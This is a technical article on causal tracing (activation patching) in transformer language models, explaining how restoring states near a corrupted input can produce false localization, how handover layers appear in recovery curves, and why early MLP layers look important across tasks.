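# False localization from interventions near the corrupted input in causal tracing

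## How causal tracing works, and what counts as close to the corruption

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a particular answer depends on. A researcher damages the input so that the network no longer gives the answer, restores some of the internal values from an undamaged run, and checks whether the answer returns. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Papers also call it activation patching, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the term "causal tracing" because some writers use it for one specific procedure and others for the whole family of methods.

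The result is usually a heat map, bright wherever restoring a value restored the answer. A bright cell can show where the network computes the answer, but a cell can also be bright because the restored value is so close to the damaged input that restoring it amounts to undoing the damage. In the second case, called false localization, the cell is bright even though nothing special happens there.

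### Positions and layers

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. One can picture a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Every cell holds a vector, which is the state of that position after that layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

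h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the state at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(i, l) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Before the first layer, the state is the embedding h(i, 0), which is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position.

Each layer adds to a running vector, called the residual stream, and passes it on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the state at any layer as the original embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added at that position so far. A layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. Noise in an embedding therefore persists through later layers unless one happens to cancel it.

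Attention computes weights over positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP and the normalisation step that rescales each vector act on each position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Hybrid models that mix in state-space layers are an exception, because those layers also move information across positions. In GPT-style models, attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so a token can influence later positions but not earlier ones.

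The model predicts its next word from the top-layer state at the last token, called the readout position. Corrupting a name near the start of the sentence can therefore affect the answer only through attention.

### Three runs and one ratio

Meng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a GPT model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the researchers pass the prompt through the model and store every state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general. The corruption site is those token positions at the embedding layer. Other researchers swap in another landmark instead of adding noise, and the choice affects the result. The patched run starts from the same corrupted embeddings, but the researchers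 overwrite the state at one chosen cell of the grid with its stored clean value. Everything computed after that cell uses a mixture of clean and corrupted states.

Writing P for the probability that the model gives to "Seattle", three quantities follow:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

recovery = indirect effect ÷ total effect

Recovery is 0 when the patch restores none of the lost probability and 1 when it restores all of it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compute the same ratio from logit differences. A logit difference is the right answer's raw score minus a wrong answer's, taken before the model turns scores into probabilities.

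The study of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, gives real numbers. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly and repeated the corruption ten times for each. On average the right word had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the paper reports the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. So

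recovery = 8.7 ÷ 18.6 ≈ 0.47

Restoring a single vector recovered nearly half of what the noise had removed, although the grid for an eight-token prompt has almost 400 cells. Meng and colleagues used this result as part of their case that middle layers recall facts, a claim that needs to be examined separately.

The 47% figure is imprecise, because an appendix to the same paper reports a restored probability of 15.0% at this location, a gain of about 6.5 points and a recovery of 35%. Picking the best layer separately for each prompt raises the average restored probability to 19.5%, a recovery of about 60%, but some of that increase comes simply from choosing the maximum each time.

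The recoveries of different states also need not sum to 1. States at the same position in neighbouring layers hold much the same information, because each is the previous one plus a small addition, so several of them can each have a recovery of 0.47. Recovery is informative only if its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is large enough. When Meng and colleagues tried much weaker noise, this gap became so small that they could hardly make out the effect of any single state.

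### What suffices and what is needed

Restoration tests which activations repair a corrupted run. Ablation instead replaces an activation in the clean run with zero, an average or its value from another input, and tests whether this breaks the run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two methods can identify different components.

Suppose components A and B feed a component C, and only C feeds the output. If C is an AND gate, it works only when A and B are both right. Both are wrong in the corrupted run, so restoring either one alone doesn't help, but restoring C repairs the answer. Ablation identifies all three components, because ablating any one of them in a clean run breaks the answer. If C is an OR gate, one correct input is enough. Restoring either A or B then repairs the answer, but ablating A alone has no effect because B is still right.

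| Circuit | Restore A or B alone | Restore C | Ablate A or B alone | Ablate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no repair | repair | answer lost | answer lost |
| C = A OR B | repair | repair | answer survives | answer lost |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proved a general version and added a third gate, in which contributions sum and either method finds every part. They sorted the connections of GPT-2 small into the three kinds of gate, using a task in which the model must work out who receives a gift in a sentence. Cutting one connection of an OR gate barely changed the output, while cutting one connection of an AND gate did about as much harm as cutting two. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, as one would expect of backups.

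A second toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda is more relevant to false localization. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron repairs the answer completely, but restoring the head alone does nothing because the "Peace" embedding is still corrupt. The head is nevertheless part of the computation, since the neuron's clean value depends on the head's output in the clean run. Similarly, a value copied from layer 20 of a clean run includes the effects of all the earlier computation that fed into it.

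So restoration tests whether the information in a value is sufficient, but not which component produced it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that activation-based methods generally have this problem, since a module may look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, even if its own parameters do not implement the ability. They instead transplant weights between two versions of a model and keep the input fixed.

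Restoration and ablation can be the same experiment. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blur or darken a photograph and ask a model about it. The prompt consists of a prefix that is identical in the clean and damaged runs, followed by image positions and then text positions. Copying the damaged image states into the clean run at some layer combines damaged image states with clean text states. Copying the clean text states into the damaged run at that layer produces the same combination, so all later layers compute the same output. The two experiments are equivalent whenever the experimenter swaps whole residual states at one layer and the two sets of positions cover everything that differs between the runs. In that case, running both provides no more evidence than running one.

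### Which values one can patch

The coarsest target is the whole residual state at one position and layer, as in the GPT-2 XL example. A finer target is the output of a single layer's attention or MLP. A single attention head is finer still, since each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse targets and moving to finer ones, down to single neurons or the path between two components.

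The choice settles how much of the damage a patch removes. Call the noise added to a token's embedding ε. After layer l, the corrupted state at that position differs from the clean one by

ε + (all the changes in attention and MLP outputs at that position up to layer l)

Restoring the whole residual state sets this difference to zero, removing both the noise and all its effects at that position up to that layer. Restoring one layer's MLP output removes only one term from the sum and leaves ε in place, so the repair is usually much smaller. Meng and colleagues found that restoring single MLP or attention outputs generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time.

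Patching an MLP output still has this problem. The inserted clean value was computed from the uncorrupted name, so it can restore information about that name to the residual stream even if the MLP did little more than pass it along.

### Two kinds of closeness

"Close to the corruption" can mean only a few layers after the embedding, or at the same token position as the corruption. In the Space Needle prompt, the last token of the name is close in both senses after layer 1, but only in position after layer 40. The word "downtown" after layer 1 is close only in depth.

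Patching at a layer close to the input does not by itself produce recovery, because a patch can only undo corruption that has reached the patched state. Before the first layer, the state at "downtown" is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, since the noise went into other tokens. Copying in the clean state therefore changes nothing, and recovery is exactly zero.

An intervention at a position close to the corruption can still fail if it comes at too late a layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a test on 320 items in which swapping names in the input cut a model's accuracy from 90.3% to 26.6%. Restoring the clean states of the name tokens gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15. Recovery then dropped to 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.17 at layer 20, and was about zero by layer 24, because information about the wrong names had already reached other positions.

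The risk of false localization is greatest when a patch is close to the corruption in both position and layer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and restored clean states one position at a time. At layer 0, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 to 4, uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. Garg and Beck also split the layer 0 effect at corrupted positions into what that layer's attention added and what the residual stream carried forward. Most of the effect was carried forward, so the patch at that layer largely restored the clean input.

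The bright cell in GPT-2 XL is harder to classify. It is close to the corruption in that it lies at a corrupted position, but it is also about a third of the way up the 48 layers, and by then the model could already have processed the name extensively.

### When recovery is informative

Full recovery is guaranteed at either end of the network. Restoring the top state at the readout position brings back the clean answer because the model computes the answer only from that state. Meng and colleagues mention in passing that this happens "naturally". At the input end, Bhutani and colleagues restore everything at the first place their software can reach and require the clean answer to return, but only to check that the code works.

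Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, most clearly distinguish patches whose effect is fixed by the architecture from patches that reveal something about the model. They gave models lists of sentences with invented labels, swapped the two labels throughout, and then patched the label tokens' keys and values (the vectors that attention matches against and copies from). Patching them at every layer reproduced the change in the answer exactly, which, they write, "only checks the harness and says nothing about the model". Patching only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, still reproduced 86% of the change. The architecture does not fix this second figure, which could have been 5%, so it is evidence about where this model reads its labels.

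Most conclusions drawn from published heat maps rest on cells between those two ends, where neither outcome is guaranteed and the restored value may contain anything from the unprocessed input to a finished answer. High recovery in a bright cell may show that the network performs computation there, or only that the patch reversed the corruption.

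## Why restoring the corrupted tokens early must recover the answer

The corrupted run differs from the clean run only in the embeddings at the corruption site. Copying all of them back gives the two runs the same input, and a network with fixed weights computes the same output from the same input. Recovery at the embedding layer is therefore exactly 1 on any task, whether or not the network is trained, so it is not evidence about how the network computes the answer.

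### A second exact case

Gao and Gao prove a less obvious result that leaves the corrupted embeddings in place. It concerns a clean and a corrupted prompt of equal length that differ only at a set of positions S. If we run the corrupted prompt and, at every layer, replace the keys and values at S with those from the clean run, then every position outside S has exactly its clean state at every layer.

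The proof goes by induction over layers. Before the first layer, the positions outside S hold the same tokens in both runs, so their embeddings agree. Suppose their states agree at the input to some layer. Attention at such a position combines the position's own query with keys and values from every position it can attend to. The query and the keys and values from outside S agree because they are computed from states that agree. The keys and values from inside S are clean because the researcher has just restored the states there. The attention output therefore agrees. The MLP works on each position separately, so its output agrees too, and the next layer receives clean states outside S. Repeating the step up to the top layer gives a clean final state at the readout position.

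The states inside S stay corrupted throughout, but they don't affect the answer because no other position receives them. This only works if the readout position is outside S. Otherwise, the corruption remains in that position's residual stream, and clean keys and values cannot remove it.

The argument doesn't require trained weights. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with pointing this out and checking it on transformers with random weights. The proof also holds for any set of positions S, including positions whose tokens carry no information about the task.

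They scored each prompt by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (2 nats is a factor of about seven). Swapping the two invented labels throughout the prompt changed this margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. Patching the label tokens' keys and values at every layer reproduced all three numbers exactly. An untrained network would have matched just as well, even though exact matches in three models look like a well-replicated discovery.

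The proof doesn't apply if the patch leaves anything out. In SmolLM3, patching the keys and values only in layers 21 to 29 moved the margin by −2.94 of the −5.55 nats, or 53%. The architecture didn't predetermine this number, because the rest of the prompt still attended to the original labels in the other layers. Keys and values were also patched separately in the eight heads in Qwen3-4B that attend most selectively to matching labels. Patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it by +0.56, in the opposite direction. The model evidently gets the identity of a label from the values.

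Gao and Gao also replaced a compliment with a complaint while keeping its label, "foo". The label tokens are identical in the two prompts, so patching them is not guaranteed to have any effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the whole change had an effect of −0.23 nats. Patching the label tokens' keys and values gave −0.02 in layers 0 to 6, −0.15 in layers 7 to 13, −0.15 in layers 14 to 20 and −0.04 in layers 21 to 27. The early layers contribute almost nothing because attention has not yet carried the class of the sentence to the label. Using a new sentence of the same class barely changed the answer, at least in Qwen3-4B. Unlike a peak at the changed token in the first layer, a peak in the middle layers at a position where the input did not change is a finding about the model.

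### Restoring at a single layer

Most heat maps restore a state at one layer and let the network recompute everything above it. Neither proof covers this kind of restoration above the embedding layer. After the first layer, attention has already moved some of the corruption to other positions, and restoring the corrupted tokens does not remove it. The restoration corrects only the information that attention moves from those tokens in later layers.

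Suppose that in a toy network with three layers, the readout position receives its whole answer from the corrupted token: a share of 0.1 in layer 1, 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.3 in layer 3, and that the shares add up. Restoring the token after layer 1 gives a recovery of 0.9, because the first share has already been transferred in corrupted form but the other two will be clean. Restoring the readout position after layer 1 gives a recovery of only 0.1, because it repairs the first share but layers 2 and 3 still bring in corrupted information from the token.

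| Restored after | Corrupted token | Readout position |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (embedding) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 1.0 |

On a heat map, the brightest cell for the corrupted token is at layer 0 and the brightest cell for the readout position is at layer 3. Layer 2 moves most of the information and is the brightest in neither column. With different shares, say 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the two brightest cells would be exactly where they are now. Writing w(k) for the share that layer k moves, in a network of L layers,

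recovery at the corrupted token after layer l = w(l+1) + … + w(L)

recovery at the readout position after layer l = w(1) + … + w(l)

w(l) = (recovery at the token after layer l−1) − (recovery at the token after layer l)

As long as no share is negative, the first curve starts at 1 and never rises, so its maximum is 1 whatever the shares are. The shares determine only the size of each drop. The biggest drop in the table, from 0.9 to 0.3, correctly identifies layer 2.

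In the toy network each row of the table adds up to 1. That holds in any linear network, with as many positions as one likes. Let d(i, l) be the clean state minus the corrupted state at position i after layer l, and let g(i, l) be the effect on the answer of a unit change in that state. Then

total effect = Σ g(i, l) · d(i, l), summed over all positions i

and restoring one position recovers exactly its own term, so the recoveries across one layer divide up the total. Real transformers are not linear, so a row can add up to more or less than 1.

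A step also shows only when information leaves the corrupted token, not where the answer forms. Suppose we add a middle token to the toy network that takes everything from the corrupted token in layer 1 and passes it to the readout position in layer 3. Restoring the corrupted token now gives 1 after layer 0 and 0 after every later layer. Restoring the readout position gives 0 until layer 3. After layers 1 and 2, only restoring the middle token repairs the answer. The step therefore occurs at layer 1, two layers before the information reaches the readout position.

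### The mirror case at the output

Recovery is as certain at the last entry in the readout column as at the first entry in the token column, because the answer depends only on the readout state after the last block. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measured this in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer state-space model that moves information along the text without attention. Jiang fine-tuned it on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Copying in the clean readout state after the last block gave a recovery of 1.000 on both tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.000 over four fine-tuned copies and 200 pairs of inputs for each. Jiang calls this result trivial and uses it to check the code.

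One block lower, recovery was 0.975 on the bits and 0.984 on the brackets. Jiang treats this as the informative cell, because one more block still processes the corrupted history at every other position. But the small shortfall shows only that the final block brings in hardly anything from other positions that changes the answer. The number would look the same whichever of the lower blocks had computed the parity.

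### The handover layer

The handover layer is the layer, or short run of layers, between the first and last layers where information about the corrupted tokens passes to other positions and restoring the corrupted tokens stops working. The architecture guarantees that it exists whenever the readout position lies outside the corruption site, because recovery at the corrupted tokens must fall from 1 to 0 across the layers. Its location depends on the model and the prompt.

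*Deneb-Vritra* has the most complete pair of curves. The model in that study is an encoder with 28 layers that chooses among several options. Each option consists of a name and a description, and the model computes its score from a marker token placed in front of them. The corrupted input moves each name to the wrong description. Besides the name tokens, the researchers restored the markers:

| Restored after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
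|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

The name curve stays below 1 even in the early layers, probably because only 86% of the names have the same number of tokens in both inputs and the researchers could not patch the rest. In the late layers, the architecture does not guarantee that the markers reach 1.00 at layer 24, because two further layers mix all the tokens before the model scores the markers.

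Both curves take their largest step at layer 16, where the name curve falls by 0.34 and the marker curve rises by 0.49. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked attention from each marker to its own name in one layer at a time and counted how often the model still followed the misplaced name. Blocking layer 16 lowered that rate by 41.2 percentage points, the most of any layer, and only layers 13, 17 and 20 also lowered it by five points or more. The marker curve makes its first jump at layer 13. This intervention restores nothing, so it could easily have singled out different layers. The result supports the rule from the toy network, at least for this model, that the step in a curve matters and its height should be ignored. Before running any experiments, the researchers had predicted that the model reads names in the first third of the network, and the high plateau of the name curve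 would have given them no reason to revise that prediction.

The bottom row of the table shows where the toy network is too simple. At layer 16, restoring the names recovers more than half of the margin and restoring the markers recovers nine tenths, so the two fractions add up to 1.46. Since the markers read the names in several layers, restoring just some of the earlier reads or just some of the later ones probably recovers much of the margin, as in an OR gate. The size of a step is therefore only a rough measure of how much a layer contributes.

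Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows more clearly how far the plateau can lie from the computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested the model on questions such as which day comes three days after Friday, copying whole residual states between 4,096 pairs of such questions. Up to about layer 17, replacing the state at the day token changed the day the model counted from. After that, it had no effect. The number of days moved to the last token earlier, by layer 15, and patching that position changed the number without changing the day in 81% of cases. The finished answer appeared at the last token around layer 18.

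Feucht and colleagues infer that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. Through further experiments on learned subspaces of the residual stream and on single neurons, they traced the addition of the two numbers to 28 neurons in the same layer's MLP, about 0.2% of the total. Patching the day token works through roughly the lower half of the 32-layer network, but the addition happens just above those layers and at a different token. Reading the patching result as the location where Llama counts days would therefore give the wrong layer and the wrong token.

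The layer at which the handover happens can differ between prompts in the same model. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) copied single residual states between prompts in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. In a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, they replaced the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt. This is restoration with the Japan prompt as the clean run. The model answered "Tokyo" when they patched any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 on. They then asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and copied in residual states from the same question about Oakland. Patching the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, and patching the last token changed it only from layer 25 on. The handover came later for the prompt with the longer chain of facts, but two prompts are far too few to establish a rule.

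Zahedi and colleagues also made a smaller edit, whose success the architecture does not guarantee. They changed only the part of the hidden state at "Dallas" that corresponds to "Texas", moving it toward "California". They found the directions for the two words by estimating how a change at the edited layer affects the model's output. At layer 21, this edit redirected the answer to the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, as often as copying the whole hidden state did. The same edit at the last token, where "Texas" is also readable a few layers later, succeeded in at most 8%. Copying the whole hidden state at the city token below the handover would have worked however the model represented Dallas, but the success of the smaller edit is evidence that the model represents the U.S. state at the city token and looks up the capital from that representation.

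### Reading the two curves together

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) rests one of its arguments on patching results that were guaranteed in advance. It compares prompts that ask for the same relation about different entities, 83 in all. Patching the entity token transferred the other entity's answer in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers and in 2–4% in late layers. Patching the final token transferred it in about 2.4% of cases in early layers and 88–97% in late ones. The paper uses the early successes to rule out the possibility that information about the entity is absent until late in the network. That conclusion is right but needed no experiment, because the prompts contain different entities and the information is therefore present from the embedding on. Where the entity is a single token, patching it at the lowest layer turns one prompt into the other. The early failures at the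 final token were also to be expected, since both prompts end in the same token. We learn something about the model only from the later layers, where the effect shifts from the entity token to the final token.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) states which results are guaranteed at the two ends of the recovery curve before interpreting the layers in between. The prompts are short stories about a family, and the model has to work out how two people are related. The researchers changed one relation word, such as "brother" to "father", and restored one state at a time, using about 30 stories per setting. In most of the pretrained models, recovery at the changed word began to fall at an earlier layer when the story involved more steps. Because the ends of the curve are the same for every story, this difference could only appear in the layers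 between them.

They also looked for layers in which recovery is low at both the changed word and the last token. In these layers, the information has left the changed word but not fully reached the last token, as with the middle token in the toy network. GPT-2 models that they had fully retrained on the task had many more of these layers than the pretrained ones. Garg and Beck found a similar spread in their number sequences. At the lowest layer, the effect of restoring a position decays sharply with its distance downstream from the nearest corrupted number, and by the late layers nearly all of the effect is at the readout position.

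Curth and colleagues found that how much restoring a cell recovers the answer depends on which prompt is used as the corrupted one. In the retrained models, restoring "brother" in a story that now had "uncle" was much less successful than restoring "uncle" in a story that now had "brother". The models attend more to words like "uncle", presumably because sibling relations are easier to resolve. So when "uncle" is the corruption, more of it has already reached later tokens by the patched layer, even though the cell and the weights are the same in both experiments.

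### Names of several tokens

The exact result at the embedding requires restoring every corrupted position. Many experiments corrupt a multi-token name but restore only one token at a time, and the curve for the name's last token can look quite different.

Suppose a name has two tokens, A and B. B's embedding contains 0.2 of the information needed for the answer, and B gathers another 0.3 from A in layer 1 and the remaining 0.5 in layer 2. The readout position then reads only B, taking shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in layers 3, 4 and 5. Restoring B alone at the embedding recovers only 0.2, because B still gathers corrupted information from A. Restoring B after layer 2 recovers the answer completely, even though A is still corrupted, because B's clean state contains everything it gathered in the clean run.

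| Restored after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Restoring both tokens gives the plateau and fall of the earlier examples. Restoring B alone gives a peak at layer 2, when B has finished gathering the name and the readout position has not started reading it. Layer 4 moves most of the answer, so the peak does not mark that layer. It is still more informative than a peak at layer 0, because the architecture does not require the last token ever to contain the whole name. The gap between the rows measures how much B has yet to gather, so running both experiments would separate the effect of gathering from that of reading.

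Several studies have found this kind of pattern. Meng and colleagues reported a peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL. More recently, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It describes adding noise to every token of a name in four models and restoring one location at a time. All four had an early site at the last token of the name in the early-to-middle layers and a late site at the answer position in the upper layers.

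*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also gives some direct evidence of gathering. It reports that in GPT-J, unlike GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs at the last token of the name has a strong effect in the very first layers. The paper suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that the model is probably "recognizing and chunking" the name there, which is what B does in layers 1 and 2 of the toy network.

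Meng and colleagues tested whether the last token of a name stands out only because it is the last corrupted token, with clean text right after it. When they also corrupted one token after the name, the early effect of the MLP outputs stayed at the end of the name, so the boundary of the corruption does not explain it. They also show individual prompts that break the pattern but don't show up in the averages, including one where restoring the last token made the answer slightly less likely.

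Averaged heat maps also hide the difference between short and long names. When a name is a single token, that token is the only corrupted one, so restoring it at the embedding gives a recovery of exactly 1. Averaging over names of different lengths mixes these guaranteed recoveries with much lower ones from longer names, so the brightness of the lowest-layer cells depends partly on how many one-token names the dataset contains.

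## Why the first layers look important for every task

Restoring the output of a single component usually repairs much less than restoring a whole state, because the noise or the wrong word stays in the residual stream. The MLP in the first layer is an exception because its output works much like a second copy of the token's embedding, which later layers use to identify the token.

### A second embedding

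An MLP reads only the state at its own position. In the first layer, this state is the token's embedding plus whatever the first attention layer has just added. Some models leave out even the attention. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the output of one layer as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

where x is the incoming state, LN is a normalisation step and FF is the MLP. Attention and the MLP both read x, so the first MLP sees only the embedding, and its output is a fixed function of the token. GPT-J and the Pythia models have the same design. In GPT-2, attention comes first and context can change the MLP's output a little, but the token at that position still dominates.

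Suppose later layers get 0.9 of their information about a token from the first MLP and 0.1 from the original embedding. A researcher changes "Paris" to "Rome" in three prompts, one each about the city's country, language and river. Restoring the first MLP's output at that token gives a recovery of 0.9 on all three prompts. Removing that output from a clean run leaves later layers with only a tenth of the information about the token, whichever prompt is used. Restoring a higher MLP that supplies only information about rivers would repair only the river answer. Someone who ran only the river prompt would see high recovery at both MLPs and couldn't tell that one matters for all three questions and the other only for rivers.

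### The evidence for a first-MLP effect

Zhang and Nanda mention the effect in a footnote. When they restored MLP outputs at the last token of a name in GPT-2 XL, the effects were large in the first three plotted layers. They attribute this to the first MLP, which they say has "significant influence on the model's outputs in GPT-2, regardless of the task". The effect appears at three layers because each point shows the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLPs, and the first three of these windows include the first MLP. They then set these layers aside and cite two papers, neither of which fully supports the claim that the first MLP matters regardless of the task.

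*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives something to a person the model should name as John. The score is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the score, while knocking out any other single MLP made little difference. But this is one task, and testing MLPs one at a time exaggerates how much the first differs from the rest. Knocking out all the other MLPs together lowered the score to −1.1, about as low as without the first MLP. The later MLPs apparently back each other up, like the inputs to an OR gate, while the first has no backup. The negative score is also odd if the first MLP only supplies the names, because a model that had lost them completely should score around zero. Some information about the names must still get through, and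 the model then prefers the wrong one.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives indirect support. It traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J, also restoring five MLP outputs at a time, and recorded the layer at which each fact had its largest recovery at any token. Many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3, and the paper treats them as stored there. With narrower windows, the peaks moved toward the first and last layers, mostly because of how the windows are cut off at the ends of the network. GPT-J's first MLP depends only on the token, so restoring its output could also produce early peaks simply by giving the model back the name that was corrupted.

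*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence from GPT-2 small. It calls the first MLP's output for a token its "effective embedding" and describes later layers as using it to identify the token at a position. It also analyses how an attention head in layer 10 distinguishes the two names in the John and Mary task. Of the components that feed into the head at the names' positions, the first MLP contributed most, so it is unsurprising that the task fails without it.

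The approximation has limits. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's input along the effective embedding, the head's attention to the relevant tokens dropped by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they used states from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the start of the text, the median drop was still 0.06, so by layer 10 the head also uses some context.

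There is less evidence across tasks. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes ablating each MLP of GPT-2 small on three tasks, such as continuing a list of numbers or months. MLPs 0 and 9 were highly important, and the paper suggests that MLP 0 may act as a "further embedding". However, the three tasks are closely related, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

In the model from *MemoryLLM* (2026), each MLP receives only the current token's embedding, without context, so one can compute its outputs in advance and store them in a table. Dropping an MLP from this model hurts most in the first few layers. A token lookup is therefore enough to make early MLPs look important. In a conventional model, dropping MLPs gives a U-shaped curve, which the paper attributes to disruption of the residual stream.

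### Deleting whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, letting the residual stream skip it. In a second experiment they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They compared the altered models' predictions with those of the intact models on a million tokens of ordinary text. The altered models kept 72–95% of their accuracy on the most likely next word. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was "catastrophic" in every model and spread the predictions over a very large number of words. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. A later version of the study covers sixteen models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and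 also finds that the damage is concentrated at both ends on three benchmarks.

Other studies also find that the first layer is unusually important. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that deleting the first layer had a large effect, while deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. They point out that earlier work had found an exceptionally important first layer in ResNets, which are image classifiers with the same kind of skip connections. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a perplexity above 10,000 after removing the first layer, in tests that included two 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B.

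Removing a middle layer seems to do much less damage. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) lists 21 of 31 layers in Llama-2-7B that each raise perplexity by less than 0.5 points when removed individually. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that skipping layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity from 19.19 to 20.17, and skipping layer 15 raises it to 20.23. Layer 5 is in the first quarter of that network, so the special sensitivity is confined to the very first layers.

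In other models, the layers that look important for every task extend further up. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma-4, which accepts images as well as text. The experiment set MLP outputs to zero in three layers at a time and measured the loss on 80 answers from one task. The intact model's loss was 0.653.

| MLPs removed at image tokens | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Layers 4–6 | +0.621 |
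| Layers 10–12 | +0.082 |
| Layers 13–15 | +0.011 |
| Layers 16–18 | +0.026 |
| Layers 19–21 | +0.044 |
| Layers 22–24 | +0.040 |

Removing the MLPs of layers 19–21 at the text tokens instead caused a drop of 0.678. Those layers are dispensable only at the image tokens, and a deletion curve that covers all positions at once would not show this difference.

### Task work, preparation or disruption

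Ablating an early layer can hurt performance for three reasons. The layer may perform a computation that this particular task requires. It may process tokens into a form that all later computation depends on. Or removing it may give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, so that they fail even though the information they need is still present.

Researchers often settle on one of these explanations without a test that could rule out the others. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that when layers were removed from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks fell most for the shallow layers. The paper concludes that the first half of the network is the core area for adding knowledge. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that zeroing an early layer of GPT-2 small almost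 completely removed the differences between two uses of an ambiguous word. The paper takes this as a sign that early layers are critical for establishing the model's predictions. Losing the words themselves, or disrupting the network generally, would have the same effect. Lad and colleagues combine two explanations, regarding the first layer as an extension of the embedding but also writing that deleting it throws the rest of the network "off distribution".

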